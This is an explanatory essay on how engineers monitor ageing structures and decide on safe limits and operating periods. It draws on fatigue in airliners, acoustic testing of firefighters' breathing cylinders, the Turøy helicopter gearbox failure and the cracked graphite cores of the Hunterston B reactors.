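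Whether a failure gives warning depends on how the structure is monitored. Part of the Carola Bridge in Dresden collapsed into the Elbe without visible warning on 11 September 2024. It was a prestressed concrete bridge, in which tensioned steel squeezes the concrete together and keeps cracks closed. Investigators blamed stress corrosion, which had cracked the steel inside the concrete, together with fatigue. The damage had built up over a long time, but routine inspections had not revealed its extent. Highways England warns that older prestressed structures with little ordinary reinforcement may fail in bending with less cracking and sagging than usual.

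After the collapse, engineers fitted acoustic sensors to the parts of the bridge that were still standing, to pick up the sound of steel wires breaking. The sensors can register a failure as it develops, because wires break one after another before the bridge gives way. But they detect only the breaks that happen after they are installed. Engineers can't work out from a count of new breaks how many wires had already broken or how many more the bridge can lose, so they still have to estimate both.

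### Widespread fatigue damage and the limit of validity

Ageing airliners can fail in a gradual but hidden way. Large areas of an aircraft contain similar details under similar stress, so fatigue cracks tend to start in many of them at around the same age. The FAA calls this *multiple site damage* when the cracks lie in one large element, for example along a line of rivets where two skin panels overlap, and *multiple element damage* when they lie in neighbouring parts, such as adjacent frames. Either pattern becomes *widespread fatigue damage* when the cracks are so large and numerous that the structure can no longer carry the load that the rules require a damaged structure to withstand.

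Inspection is a poor defence against widespread fatigue damage. Small cracks are hard to find, and the FAA's *Aging Airplane Program* (2010) warns that they may link up and grow so fast that the structure fails before anyone can inspect it. The cracks may grow for a long time, but they give warning only during the last part of that growth. Because widespread fatigue damage is defined by loss of strength, an aircraft found to have it is already weaker than the rules allow. The FAA considers this damage certain to occur if an aircraft flies for long enough without intervention.

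In the Aloha Airlines accident of 1988, the fuselage failed without the expected warning, a flap of skin opening. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the Boeing 737-200 lost a section of its upper fuselage about five metres long. The FAA later named the accident as one reason for its programme on ageing aircraft, along with the number of aircraft flying beyond their original design goals and a 1991 Act of Congress.

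The programme introduced or strengthened several kinds of inspection. The FAA required inspections based on *damage tolerance*, a structure's ability to do its job safely with a known amount of damage, and added programmes for corrosion and old repairs. It also reviewed manufacturers' existing service instructions to decide where inspection was enough and where airlines should be required to modify the structure. The last element was the limit of validity, which the FAA proposed in 2006 and issued as a final rule in November 2010, more than 22 years after the accident.

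Until then, the FAA had dealt with widespread fatigue damage by ordering emergency inspections and repairs whenever someone discovered it in service. Under the new rule, manufacturers of large airliners have to show in advance that it will not occur before the aircraft reaches its limit. During the consultation, some people asked the FAA to require maintenance programmes instead of a limit. The final rule adopts part of this idea by letting a manufacturer rely on inspections and modifications to reach its chosen limit. The FAA then makes those inspections and modifications compulsory, but the limit still applies.

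The FAA also changed the limit's name from "initial operational limit" in the draft to a term that refers to the validity of the engineering data behind the maintenance programme. Beyond the range of those data, engineers may not know which places to inspect, so inspecting more often does not solve the problem.

The FAA expected the rule to force only one aircraft into retirement in 20 years, at a present-value cost of about $3.6 million. It estimated $4.8 million in benefits from planning maintenance instead of reacting to discoveries of damage, not counting the value of preventing accidents. But the agency had also made the rule cheaper by dropping a requirement to check most repairs and modifications for widespread fatigue damage. The limit therefore applies mainly to the structure as the manufacturer designed it, and airlines have to deal with most later changes under separate rules.

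A record of clean inspections is not enough to extend the limit. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Extended limit of validity*, anyone may apply for an extension, but it is treated as a major design change. The FAA says in a supporting statement that the applicant must demonstrate that the aircraft will be free of widespread fatigue damage up to the new limit. The applicant supplies test evidence and analysis, along with any available service experience and results of *teardown inspections*, in which engineers take apart aircraft with very high numbers of flights or hours and look for cracks that normal inspections would miss. A teardown can reveal damage in the oldest aircraft before most of the fleet reaches the same age. If the new limit depends on extra maintenance, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the applicant to write that maintenance into the aircraft's mandatory limitations,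 and the extended limit is as binding as the old one.

Monitoring may deserve a larger role here. Pfingstl and colleagues point out that widespread fatigue damage threatens a known set of components rather than the whole airframe. Permanent sensors could monitor those components continuously, and some researchers have proposed extending service goals on that basis. The sensors add weight, though, and the extra fuel could cost more than the longer life is worth. They would also add little warning time unless they could detect cracks much smaller than those inspectors reliably find today.

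## Proving that the monitor detects damage in time

A long warning time is useful only if the monitor detects the damage while someone can still act. A service record without alarms is weak evidence that it will, because the monitor may have missed damage or there may have been none to detect. Engineers therefore test the monitor on damage of known size.

### Measuring detection probability

Large flaws are easier to find than small ones, so engineers plot detection probability as a curve against flaw size. To measure it they prepare a set of specimens, grow fatigue cracks of various lengths in some and leave the others sound. Inspectors examine the whole set without knowing which specimens are cracked. Afterwards the engineers can break the specimens open, measure the cracks exactly and fit a curve to the finds and misses. A common choice is:

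$$P(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta \ln a)}}$$

Here $a$ is the crack length, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted to the results. If the curve gives a detection probability of 50 per cent at 1 mm and 90 per cent at 2 mm, it gives 10 per cent at 0.5 mm and about 99 per cent at 4 mm. Inspectors will sometimes find a half-millimetre crack, but a safety case should not rely on detecting one.

The trial has to resemble the real inspection. A sawn notch can be easier to find than a tight fatigue crack, and a clean specimen on a bench is easier to inspect than a painted part overhead.

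The usual standard in aviation is the flaw size that inspectors find at least 90 per cent of the time, shown with 95 per cent confidence. The simplest way to meet it is to present 29 flaws of that size and find all of them. If the true detection probability were only 90 per cent, the chance of 29 finds in a row would be:

$$0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$$

If the probability of detecting each flaw were 90 per cent, the chance of finding all 29 would be 4.7 per cent, which is below the 5 per cent limit. A lower detection probability would make a perfect score even less likely. With 28 flaws the chance is 5.2 per cent, which is just too high. If inspectors miss one flaw, they need to find 45 out of 46 to meet the same standard. The trial also needs sound specimens, because an instrument that raised an alarm every time would also score 29 out of 29.

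### Sensors fixed to the structure

Permanently installed sensors are harder to qualify than a hand-held probe. An inspector can try one probe on 29 cracked specimens, but an installed sensor is glued in place and its performance depends on its installation, so 29 trials need 29 separate cracks, each with its own sensor. Repeated readings of one crack do not count as separate trials, because failed glue, or a crack running in a direction to which the sensor barely responds, would make all of them poor.

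A fixed sensor may easily detect a 2 mm crack 20 mm away but miss the same crack at 200 mm, and unlike an inspector's probe, it can't be moved closer. The detection curve therefore has to cover the crack's distance and direction from the sensor as well as its size.

Sensors, glue and wiring also deteriorate. An inspector can check a probe against a reference specimen before each use, but an engineer may be unable to remove an installed sensor to check it the same way. A trial with new sensors is therefore poor evidence about their performance 15 years later. The owner needs trials with aged sensors and a way to tell whether the absence of a damage signal is due to a sound structure or a failed sensor.

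Installed sensors do keep one large advantage over periodic inspection, which is that they can take a reading on every flight.

### Setting the inspection interval

Suppose a crack takes 6,000 flights to grow from the size that inspectors can reliably detect to the size at which the part fails. Inspecting every 2,000 flights gives about three chances to find it. If each inspection has a 90 per cent chance of success and the misses are independent, the chance of missing the crack all three times is:

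$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

If each inspection has a 10 per cent chance of missing a crack, and the misses are independent, the chance that three inspections all miss it is 0.1 per cent. But misses often share a cause. Sealant may cover the crack, or the procedure may send every inspector to the wrong side of a bracket. If the same cause spoils all three inspections, the chance of missing the crack can be as high as 10 per cent. More frequent inspections do not solve this problem, because if 2 per cent of cracks lie where the probe cannot reach, inspectors will miss at least 2 per cent however often they look. A second method with different weaknesses would help more.

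"About three" inspections is also slightly too high. In the worst case, the inspections come 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 flights after the crack becomes detectable, so the third coincides with failure. If the airline also needs up to 500 flights to arrange a repair, only the first two inspections are useful, and the chance of failure is 1 per cent even if misses are independent. With inspections every 1,800 flights, the third would come at 5,400 flights, in time for the repair.

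The 6,000-flight warning time must start at the crack size that inspectors can reliably find. Starting at the smallest crack anyone has ever found would overstate it.

### Thresholds and false alarms

Most monitors produce a number, and someone has to decide which value should raise an alarm. Suppose readings from sound parts average 0, readings from parts with a dangerous crack average 4, and both vary randomly around their averages with a standard deviation of 1. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the choice of threshold has these effects:

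| Alarm threshold | False alarms per 1,000 readings of sound parts | Misses per 1,000 readings of cracked parts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 23 | 23 |
| 2.5 | 6 | 67 |
| 3.0 | 1 | 159 |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 removes almost all the false alarms but makes misses seven times as common. It also shortens the warning time, since a crack has to grow larger before it reliably triggers the alarm.

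A low threshold causes more false alarms. If one part in 1,000 is cracked, a threshold of 2 produces about 23 false alarms for each real one. Staff who repeatedly open gearboxes and find no damage may respond more slowly to the next alarm. Taking a reading on every flight creates more chances for a false alarm, so engineers often require several high readings in succession. This reduces false alarms if the errors are independent, but it also delays the real alarm, which shortens the warning time just as a late inspection does.

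### Gas cylinders: a monitor checked by bursting

American firefighters carry air in aluminium cylinders wrapped in carbon fibre. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT-CFFC Basic Requirements* gives these cylinders a service life of 15 years, which the department may extend to as much as 30. A cylinder must withstand at least 3.4 times its service pressure before it bursts, or 15,300 pounds per square inch (psi) for a service pressure of 4,500 psi. The conventional check is a hydrostatic test every five years, in which a tester fills the cylinder with water, raises the pressure to 7,500 psi and measures how far the cylinder expands.

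Modal acoustic emission is an alternative in which sensors on the outside of the cylinder record stress waves from the composite wrap as the pressure rises. Engineers use the frequencies of these waves to distinguish cracking resin, separating layers and breaking fibres. ISO (2019), the international standards body, explains that an older acoustic method for metal cylinders was not appropriate for composite ones.

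Digital Wave Corporation's *Use of Modal Acoustic Emission (MAE) for life extension* (2014) reports a study of 100 cylinders that fire departments had retired after 15 years. The federal government commissioned the study, but the company supplies the acoustic equipment and so had an interest in the result. Its engineers pressurized each cylinder selected for bursting to test pressure twice, applied the acoustic criteria, and then raised the pressure until the cylinder burst. This let them compare each acoustic assessment with the cylinder's actual strength.

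Burst tests also led to one of the main rejection criteria. In an earlier programme for the US Navy, the background acoustic energy began to oscillate at about 62 per cent of the burst pressure. In the new study the average was 60.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points. If the oscillation starts at or below test pressure, the cylinder is probably too weak, and the tester rejects it. Testers also reject a cylinder if a single event releases too much energy, if more than about 6,000 filaments break at once, or if the activity does not die away while the pressure is steady.

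Three of the 81 cylinders that the engineers burst fell below the minimum, and the acoustic test had rejected all three. Two had deep notches that the engineers had cut on purpose. The third had no deliberate damage and had passed visual inspection. The conventional expansion measurement passed all three. The acoustic test raised one false alarm, on a notched cylinder that burst at 16,020 psi.

The acoustic test was thus right about 80 of 81 cylinders, but passing every cylinder untested would have been right about 78. The better measure of detection is that the test found all threebad cylinders. A test with a true detection probability of only 37 per cent would find three out of three about one time in 20, so the result falls far short of the 29-of-29 standard.

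The burst data also suggest that the oscillation criterion can miss some weak cylinders. A cylinder that bursts just below the minimum burst pressure would, on average, start to oscillate at about 9,300 psi, but the test only goes up to 7,500 psi. At the average ratio of oscillation pressure to burst pressure, the criterion would reject only cylinders that burst below about 12,400 psi. One of the two weak notched cylinders passed the criterion and failed the test only because of the energy of a single event. This gap is less alarming because 12,400 psi is still more than 2.7 times the service pressure, and Digital Wave found that notched cylinders tended to start oscillating earlier.

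Inspectors also found pitting or corrosion in the aluminium liners of 62 per cent of the cylinders, most probably because testers had left water inside after the five-yearly hydrostatic tests. The conventional re-test may therefore have damaged many of the cylinders it was meant to check. Digital Wave put 15 corroded cylinders through up to 10,000 pressure cycles to simulate 20 more years of use. Six of the seven untreated cylinders leaked, compared with one of the eight that the engineers had first pressurised to 8,500 psi to blunt the cracks. None burst. The acoustic sensors recorded no signals during the cycling that the engineers regarded as a threat to the structure, even though seven cylinders leaked. A pass in the acoustic test is therefore evidence that a cylinder will not burst, but is little help in predicting whether it will leak.

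Severe impacts showed the same limitation. The engineers dropped ten cylinders 15 feet on to concrete, then cycled five and burst the other five. All five cycled cylinders leaked, the first after 3,819 cycles, or about seven and a half years of simulated use. Digital Wave argued that an acoustic test every five years would find such damage in time, but its criteria passed all five cylinders used for the burst tests. Those cylinders did meet the minimum burst pressure, so the criteria had judged their strength correctly.

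Other studies support the claim that old cylinders are strong. Transport Canada (2021) found that cylinders at or near 15 years still exceeded the burst strength required of new ones and could withstand about another 15 years of pressure cycles. In a follow-up study published by PHMSA, ten cylinders went through 24,000 cycles after 15 years of service and then met the burst requirement for new ones. These results are good evidence for extending the life of the design, but weaker evidence that the monitor works, because showing that it detects weak cylinders requires testing it on some.

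### What the cylinder permits allow

PHMSA, which regulates hazardous cargo as well as pipelines, approved the acoustic method through special permits for the company, now called Hexagon Digital Wave. Under PHMSA's *DOT-SP 16320* (2022), a cylinder that passes may stay in service for another five years, and may repeat the process until it is 30 years old. PHMSA also requires the company to take a random sample of cylinders after 18, 21, 24 and 27 years of service and put them through burst, pressure-cycling, notch and impact tests. If the sampled cylinders fail, PHMSA may return the design to a 15-year limit. This sampling suits a large population of similar cylinders, but not a one-of-a-kind structure, whose owner has no spare to destroy.

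A second permit, PHMSA's *DOT-SP 20396* (2024), lets testers use the acoustic method in place of the hydrostatic test and internal visual inspection, but does not extend the cylinder's service life. Testers who use gas avoid putting water in the cylinder, but the permit also lets them skip the inspection that found the corroded liners in the 2014 study.

Both permits cover only the risks of transporting the cylinders, not of using them in breathing apparatus. In 2018, NIOSH, the US workplace safety institute that approves such apparatus, asked the public how the life extensions might affect this use (NIOSH, 2019).

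The life-extension permit was due to expire on 31 August 2026, and the other permit on 30 September 2026. Anyone who wants to rely on either now has to check whether PHMSA has renewed it or kept it in force. PHMSA's *Hazardous Materials* (2026) relaxed the deadline for renewal applications from 60 days before expiry to the expiry date, but only from 3 September. Ultrasonic testing of certain metal cylinders has a firmer legal basis, because in August 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation moved that method from a special permit into the general regulations, with a test every ten years.

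### Turøy: a gear that cracked below its surface

On 29 April 2016 an Airbus EC225 helicopter was carrying 11 passengers and two crew from a Norwegian oil platform to Bergen. According to the FAA's *Airbus Helicopters EC 225 LP Super Puma*, the main gearbox failed without warning about a minute after the helicopter levelled off, and the rotor came off. The helicopter fell on a small island near Turøy, killing everyone on board.

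The Accident Investigation Board Norway (2018) traced the failure to one of eight planet gears, which circle a central gear and help carry the engines' power to the rotor. Each planet gear turns on rollers that run along its inner surface. Debris probably entered the failed gear's bearing and scratched one or more rollers, which then hardened a band of the surface and left tiny pits in it. A fatigue crack started at one of the pits.

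The designers had assumed that such damage would make metal flake off the surface, and that maintenance staff would find the flakes before the gear failed. Instead, the crack grew beneath the surface, through the hardened outer layer and into the body of the gear, then turned towards the teeth and broke the gear. Before the accident, the gear had shed flakes from only 28 square millimetres of its surface, the area of a circle 6 mm across.

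The helicopter had two monitoring systems, and both appear to have worked as designed:

- Magnetic chip detectors collect metal particles from the gearbox oil. They caught only 12 per cent of particles from this part of the gearbox, and staff had found none on them since the gearbox was fitted. If each particle independently had a 12 per cent chance of reaching a detector, the gear would have had to shed about 18 particles to give a 90 per cent chance of catching one.
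- A vibration monitor tracked the rotating parts. Its data showed no abnormal trend, and the Accident Investigation Board Norway concluded that its design could not detect fatigue fractures in these gears.

Having two monitors therefore gave no more protection than having a single poor one. Certification rules required gearboxes to have chip detectors but did not specify what share or size of particles the detectors had to catch.

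The warning time was also unknown. The cracks took at most 260 flight hours to develop, the time since mechanics had installed the gearbox in this helicopter, but the investigators could not determine a reliable minimum. Without a minimum, engineers cannot calculate a safe inspection interval, even with a perfect detector.

In 2009, a closely related helicopter had crashed off Scotland after the same kind of planet gear failed. Maintenance staff had found a single magnetic particle about 36 flight hours before the crash, but because of a misunderstanding, nobody opened the gearbox. The manufacturer and the European regulator, EASA, responded by removing a ring of magnets that kept particles from the main detector and by tightening inspections. They considered these changes enough to detect flaking early.

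Another clue was that mechanics removed more than nine in ten of these gears before the end of their planned operating time, mostly because of dents, corrosion or pitting. Airbus Helicopters did not cut open the rejected gears, so nobody knows whether others already had cracks below the surface.

After the Turøy accident, the authorities required operators to remove gears with one supplier's bearings, retire the remaining gears earlier, improve detection and check more often. The Norwegian board recommended performance requirements for chip detectors. It also doubted that any warning system could be efficient and early enough, and recommended a gearbox design that would remain safe if a part like these gears failed.

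The manufacturer had run tests after the 2009 accident to establish how that gear had failed, but engineers did not fully examine how particles moved through the oil, or how many the detectors caught, until after the second accident. They could have measured this earlier with a seeded-fault test, in which they run a machine with a deliberately damaged part. Engineers had already presented results from one such test programme, for a monitor on the SH-60 helicopter, at the NATO meeting in 1998.

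A monitor needs its own test programme. For a detector that catches metal chips from a gear, the engineers have to run the test until the gear breaks. If they stop at the first chip, they learn that the detector can catch one, but not how many hours remain before the gear breaks. They also need to test several gears, because one may shed a lot of metal and another almost none.

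## Setting limits and operating periods: the UK's cracked reactor cores

An owner with a proven monitor still has to decide how much damage to allow and how long the system may run before the next check. Civil engineers have a general procedure for such decisions, the *observational method*, which they developed for building in ground they cannot fully explore in advance. Britain's nuclear regulator has accepted similar reasoning for reactors whose graphite cores are cracking.

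### The observational method

The American engineer Ralph Peck set out the method in a 1969 lecture. Soil varies from place to place, and a design that would be safe in the worst conceivable ground can be very expensive. Peck proposed that engineers design for the most probable conditions instead. Before work starts, they calculate what their instruments should read under those conditions and under the worst ones, and decide how they will respond to each significant deviation they can foresee. During construction, they take measurements and adapt the work to what they find.

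Eurocode 7, the European standard for ground engineering, has similar requirements. Before construction, engineers must set acceptable limits of behaviour and show that the ground will probably stay within them. They must also plan monitoring that would reveal trouble early enough for them to act, and have a contingency plan in case trouble is found.

Suppose a wall holds back the soil beside a deep excavation, and the building next door can tolerate 40 mm of wall movement. The engineers plan to install extra props if the wall moves 25 mm. Processing a reading takes one day and installing the props takes three. If the wall moves 2 mm a day and passes 25 mm just after a reading, daily readings get the props in place after five days, when the wall has moved 35 mm. With weekly readings it would take 11 days, and the wall would have moved 47 mm, which is more than the building can tolerate.

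Peck required that engineers be able to change the design during the work, for example by adding props to a half-finished excavation. Nobody can replace the cracked bricks inside a reactor core, so EDF, which runs Britain's gas-cooled reactors, has to adapt in other ways, mainly by shortening the next operating period or keeping the reactor shut down.

### Why the bricks crack and why it matters

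Hunterston B, a power station in North Ayrshire, had two advanced gas-cooled reactors, Reactor 3 and Reactor 4. *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020), a decision report by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes the core of each as about 3,000 graphite fuel bricks, 825 mm high and 460 mm across. Keys fit into slots called keyways on the outside of the bricks and hold neighbouring bricks together. The graphite slows neutrons to sustain the nuclear reaction. It also forms the channels that hold the fuel, guide the control rods and direct the cooling gas.

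Years of neutron irradiation shrink the graphite and build up stress inside the bricks. The stress concentrates at the keyways, where cracks start late in the reactor's life and run the full height of the brick. Engineers had long expected this cracking. ONR's inspectors consider that a brick with a single crack up to 6 mm wide behaves much like an intact one. Wider cracks and bricks that have split into two or more pieces matter more because they let the core distort.

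A distorted channel could obstruct a control rod. Each reactor had 81 rods, which absorb neutrons and shut the reactor down when they drop into the core. Twelve of them were extra flexible and could shut down the reactor on their own, and a nitrogen system could then keep it shut down. EDF counted the flexible rods and the nitrogen system as additional protection, but its safety case had to show that all 81 rods would enter the core when required, even in an earthquake of a severity expected only once in 10,000 years.

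The chance of such an earthquake during a six-month operating period is about 1 in 20,000, so normal operation was very unlikely to test this part of the safety case.

### The argument for each operating period

EDF had to build the same argument each time it asked to run a reactor:

1. Inspect a sample of channels while the reactor is shut down, and estimate the cracking in the whole core.
2. Forecast, with high confidence, the worst cracking at the end of the proposed period.
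3. Show that the core would still do its safety job with substantially more damage than that.
4. Run the reactor only for the period over which a margin remains between the forecast and the damage shown to be tolerable.
5. Shut down, inspect again and make a new case for any further operation.

Inspectors film the inside of the fuel channels and measure their shape. ONR's *An operational safety case for Hunterston B R3 to a core burn-up* (2020) puts the minimum sample at 10 per cent of the fuel channels. EDF feeds the results into a program called CrackSim, which starts with a range of plausible cracking rates and narrows it as inspection data come in. The program then estimates how many bricks are cracked now and how many will be cracked later. EDF normally uses the number of cracked bricks that the core has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding, according to the model.

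That confidence depends on the model being right. In 2020, EDF added new observations from Reactor 4 and recalculated the number of cracked bricks already in Reactor 3, which had not run in the meantime. The 99.9 per cent figure rose from 505 to 570, but the forecast for six months ahead hardly changed, and the estimate of bricks with two or more cracks fell from 46 to 38. ONR also commissioned its own forecast from the government's Health and Safety Laboratory. The laboratory's six-month total of 760 was close to EDF's 781, but the laboratory expected 24 bricks with three or more cracks and EDF expected nine. Inspectors had not yet seen any bricks with that many cracks.

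### Reactor 3 passes its limit

Until 2018 the safety case used two limits on the number of cracked bricks. EDF undertook not to exceed the *operating allowance* of 350 while the reactor ran. The *tolerance level* of 700 was the highest number at which EDF's analysis had shown the core to be safe. Separate limits applied to wide cracks and to bricks with two cracks.

EDF shut down Reactor 3 for inspection in March 2018. According to ONR's *Return to service safety case for Reactor 4 following core inspection results* (2019), the company had told the regulator beforehand how it would respond to the findings. The reactor would run until September if the findings matched EDF's expectations, or for a shorter period if they were somewhat worse. If the representative sample contained more than 13 newly cracked bricks, EDF would need a new safety case before restarting.

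The inspectors found 25 cracked bricks. Fourteen had cracked at the keyways, as expected. The other 11 had cracked because a neighbouring brick had opened and pushed against them, a process that the forecasts did not include. EDF kept the reactor shut. Most of the other findings met the criteria for restarting, so EDF could have argued for another run if no figure had been agreed in advance.

In June and July, inspectors examined 38 more fuel channels, chosen because they were close to known cracks, and found 70 cracked bricks in 26 of them. That was a higher proportion than in March, which suggested that bricks might still be cracking with the reactor off, so the inspectors re-examined 17 channels. Most had not changed, but one brick that had been sound in March now had a full-height crack, so shutdown had greatly slowed the damage but not stopped it.

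Harrison and Fannin (2019), in *Update on Hunterston B*, a presentation by two ONR officials, gave these estimates:

| | Reactor 3 | Reactor 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Channels inspected in 2018, out of 308 | 86 | 34 |
| Estimated number of cracked bricks | 377 | 209 |
| Estimate at 99.9 per cent confidence | 505 | 319 |

(The last row comes from ONR's 2019 assessment.) The figure of 86 probably overstates the sample. EDF Energy's *Community update* lists 28 channels in March and 58 in the summer, which add up to 86, but the 58 include the 17 repeat inspections and 11 control rod channels. Inspectors had probably seen about a fifth of the fuel channels.

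On either estimate, Reactor 3 had more than 350 cracked bricks, so it had probably passed its allowance while still running. Nobody could have known, because inspectors can count cracks only when the reactor is shut down, and had last counted them in January 2017. The forecast was supposed to keep the reactor within the allowance between inspections, but it failed because it left out one way that bricks crack. The core was still well below the tolerance level of 700, so this second limit protected against an error in the forecast, provided that EDF's analysis of the damaged core was right.

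The inspections also found that some cracked bricks had shed small pieces of graphite, which could drift in the gas and block the cooling of the fuel. The existing safety case had not covered this problem. By 2019 inspectors had counted seven fragments and 51 smaller pieces in the two reactors. According to The Ferret's *Safety fears as Hunterston’s cracked nuclear reactors start to crumble*, EDF described the risks as theoretical and extremely unlikely. ONR found significant uncertainty in the likelihood of a blockage and told its inspectors to assume one could occur about once in 10,000 years of operation. It also required better arguments about debris before any longer run.

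### Four months for Reactor 4

Reactor 4 was an easier case because it was about nine months younger than Reactor 3, and even the cautious estimate of 319 cracked bricks was within the allowance of 350. The reactor would soon have exceeded that allowance, though, so EDF asked to raise it to 700 and the tolerance level to 1,331. A 1,331-brick tolerance level represents a core in which every fuel brick in five central layers has cracked, along with a fifth of those in the layer above.

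In August 2019 ONR allowed Reactor 4 to run for about four months. Harrison and Fannin give the forecast for the end of that period as 467 cracked bricks, about a third of the new tolerance level. The permission also rested on a comparison with Reactor 3, where inspectors had already seen more cracking than Reactor 4 would have after the four months, so the forecast for Reactor 4 did not depend entirely on the model. The first reactor to reach a given age gives the operator early information about the others, much as a fatigue test does for a fleet of aircraft.

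EDF shut the reactor down on 10 December 2019, when it reached the permitted limit. Inspectors examined 35 fuel channels and found cracking within the range EDF had forecast. The inspection also tested the revised model, which now included cracks that spread from one brick to another.

Four months is short compared with the two years CS 470 allows for monitoring a weak bridge. ONR sets the limit in *burn-up*, the total energy the core has produced, rather than in calendar time. Irradiation causes the damage, so burn-up measures the relevant use, as equivalent flight hours do for an aircraft.

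### Why EDF dropped the allowance

EDF's next case for Reactor 3 had no operating allowance at all. It kept the tolerance level of 1,331, forecast the cracking after six and 12 months, and asked to run for six. These were the forecasts at 99.9 per cent confidence:

| | After 6 months | After 12 months | Tolerance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cracked bricks | 781 | 943 | 1,331 |
| Bricks with two or more cracks | 49 | 68 | 300 |

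ONR's graphite inspector described the old allowance as effectively arbitrary. EDF had set it above the forecast to show confidence that the core would not reach it, and had usually put the tolerance level, the damage the core could tolerate, at about twice the allowance. The new case still had a forecast, a tolerance level above it, and a limit on burn-up. The inspector concluded that dropping the allowance was "of no practical consequence".

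There is a good argument for a burn-up limit, because operators can read burn-up every day and so keep within the limit. They can't count cracks while the reactor is running, as Reactor 3 had shown.

When asked about EDF's motive in April 2020, ONR's head of assessment, Steve Harrison, said he believed the company wanted to move attention away from bricks with single cracks, which matter least. But the six-month forecast of 781 was also above the allowance of 700 that ONR had accepted for Reactor 4 the year before, so EDF would have had to ask for another increase if it had kept the allowance.

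### What supported the earthquake case

EDF could learn from inspections how many bricks had cracked, but not whether the rods would drop into a cracked core during an earthquake. To assess that, engineers calculated how the ground would shake the concrete vessel around the reactor, how the vessel would shake the core, and how far the channels would bend. They then compared the bent channels with shapes that a rod could enter.

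Physical tests supported the calculations. The University of Bristol built a quarter-scale model of a core and shook it on an earthquake table so that engineers could compare its movements with those predicted. Other engineers dropped control rods into deliberately distorted channels on test rigs. EDF reported that the flexible rods entered channels much more distorted than those it predicted for the reactor. The safety case therefore included testing beyond normal conditions, but on models and rigs rather than the reactor itself.

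Between inspections, EDF also recorded the forces on fuel as machines moved it through the channels, tested how control rods moved and dropped, and compared the power of different channels. These checks could reveal a badly distorted core in normal operation. But EDF said they gave only limited support to the claim that the core would tolerate an earthquake.

The calculations were also less certain than the crack counts. EDF was able to raise the limits in 2019 partly because a revised model of the building predicted less shaking at the core. It later found that the core model did not properly represent the building's rocking, and that the keys between the ends of the bricks could be up to 45 per cent weaker than it had assumed. Both errors had made the core look safer than it was. The 2019 permission for Reactor 4 was based on the earlier figures, although that reactor had a large margin.

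The corrected model showed many more overloaded keys in an earthquake, and ONR asked whether some of the bricks would crack instead. EDF calculated that the shaking could leave up to 100 more bricks with two or more cracks. With the 49 in the six-month forecast, the total would be about 150, half the tolerance level for such bricks. ONR accepted this margin and in August 2020 allowed Reactor 3 to run for six months. The reactor had been shut down for almost two and a half years.

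Unlike earlier cases, this one did not show any margin beyond the tolerance level. ONR gave permission, but its inspector thought that the method was "approaching its limit of viability" and that any later case would need more realistic assumptions in place of some of the cautious ones. Reactor 3 would also become more heavily cracked than any other reactor of its kind, so EDF could no longer learn from one with more cracking.

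### Did EDF move the limits when it reached them?

ONR (2020) published the minutes of a call it held with campaigners that April. One participant accused EDF of "changing the goal posts". Another, Rita Holmes, said the public would find it hard to understand why the allowance had gone, and asked ONR to confirm that the tolerance level would not rise again. Harrison replied that ONR and EDF had not discussed the figure for later cases.

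It did rise. A year later, ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7799* (2021) gave both reactors a final period of about six months, with a damage limit of 1,900 bricks. The sequence looks like this:

| Safety case | Operating allowance | Tolerated damage | Of which two or more cracks | Forecast total at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 2018, both reactors | 350 | 700 | 350 | – |
| August 2019, Reactor 4 | 700 | 1,331 | 400 | 467 |
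| August 2020, Reactor 3 | none | 1,331 | 300 | 781 |
| April 2021, Reactor 3 | none | 1,900 | 600 | 947 |
| April 2021, Reactor 4 | none | 1,900 | 600 | 929 |

The headline limit nearly tripled in about three years, and each increase came when a reactor needed it to keep operating. If an owner can always find an analysis to support a higher limit, the limit never forces the owner to stop operating.

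ONR replied that EDF had changed how it presented the case, but that ONR's requirement had stayed the same. EDF still had to show a clear margin between the forecast damage and the damage the core could tolerate. The tolerance level's full name, "currently established damage tolerance level", supports this reading. The level was the amount of damage the evidence showed the core could tolerate, not the point at which the core would fail, so better evidence could legitimately raise it. Holmes also asked what would finally end operation. Harrison answered that every rod must still be able to enter the core in an earthquake, rather than giving a maximum number of cracks.

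ONR did more than approve EDF's requests. When EDF first submitted its case for Reactor 3 in June 2019, ONR found the treatment of debris, the building model, the strength of the keys and cracking during an earthquake all unsatisfactory. The reactor stayed shut for another 14 months. Between the 2019 and 2020 cases, the limit on bricks with more serious cracking also fell from 400 to 300, while the overall limit, which critics were watching, stayed at 1,331.

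The 2021 increase is harder to judge. EDF had added friction between the bricks to its earthquake model. Friction is real, and Harrison had said in 2020 that including it would be reasonable, but leaving it out had been one of the cautious assumptions that protected against errors elsewhere. EDF's revised case therefore relied more on the model being right. But the forecasts were only about half the new limit, and even the least favourable variants gave no more than 123 bricks with two or more cracks, against a limit of 600.

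ONR made the final restarts conditional on satisfactory inspections. According to The Ferret, a Scottish investigative news outlet, Hunterston B closed in January 2022, more than a year earlier than planned.

### Heysham 2 and Torness

EDF has since used the same approach at two newer stations, Heysham 2 in Lancashire and Torness in East Lothian. In ONR's heavily redacted *EC 371321 / 371221 Long Term KWR Cracking Safety Case Graphite Assessment* (2024), the inspector writes that in an earthquake all of the control rods must go "all the way in, all of the time". Both stations have backup systems that inject nitrogen or boron beads, but EDF's safety case relies only on the rods for protection in a severe earthquake.

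The inspector accepted the case but rejected one of its claims. When EDF estimated how far gaps would open between the bricks that line the nitrogen channels, it assumed that *creep*, the slow deformation of graphite under stress, would limit them. The inspector thought creep was too complex and too hard to validate in this setting to support the claim. A colleague then assessed the larger gaps expected without creep and found that they would not meaningfully weaken the nitrogen system.

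During the assessment, EDF also found errors in its analysis for two other stations, Heysham 1 and Hartlepool, and the same errors could affect this case. They concerned the temperature of the bricks and the strength of some of the connections between them. EDF expected little effect, because the results had hardly changed when it modelled much weaker connections. It ordered new calculations, which would take about two months. ONR decided not to wait for them, since few new cracks would appear in that time, but required EDF to share the results.

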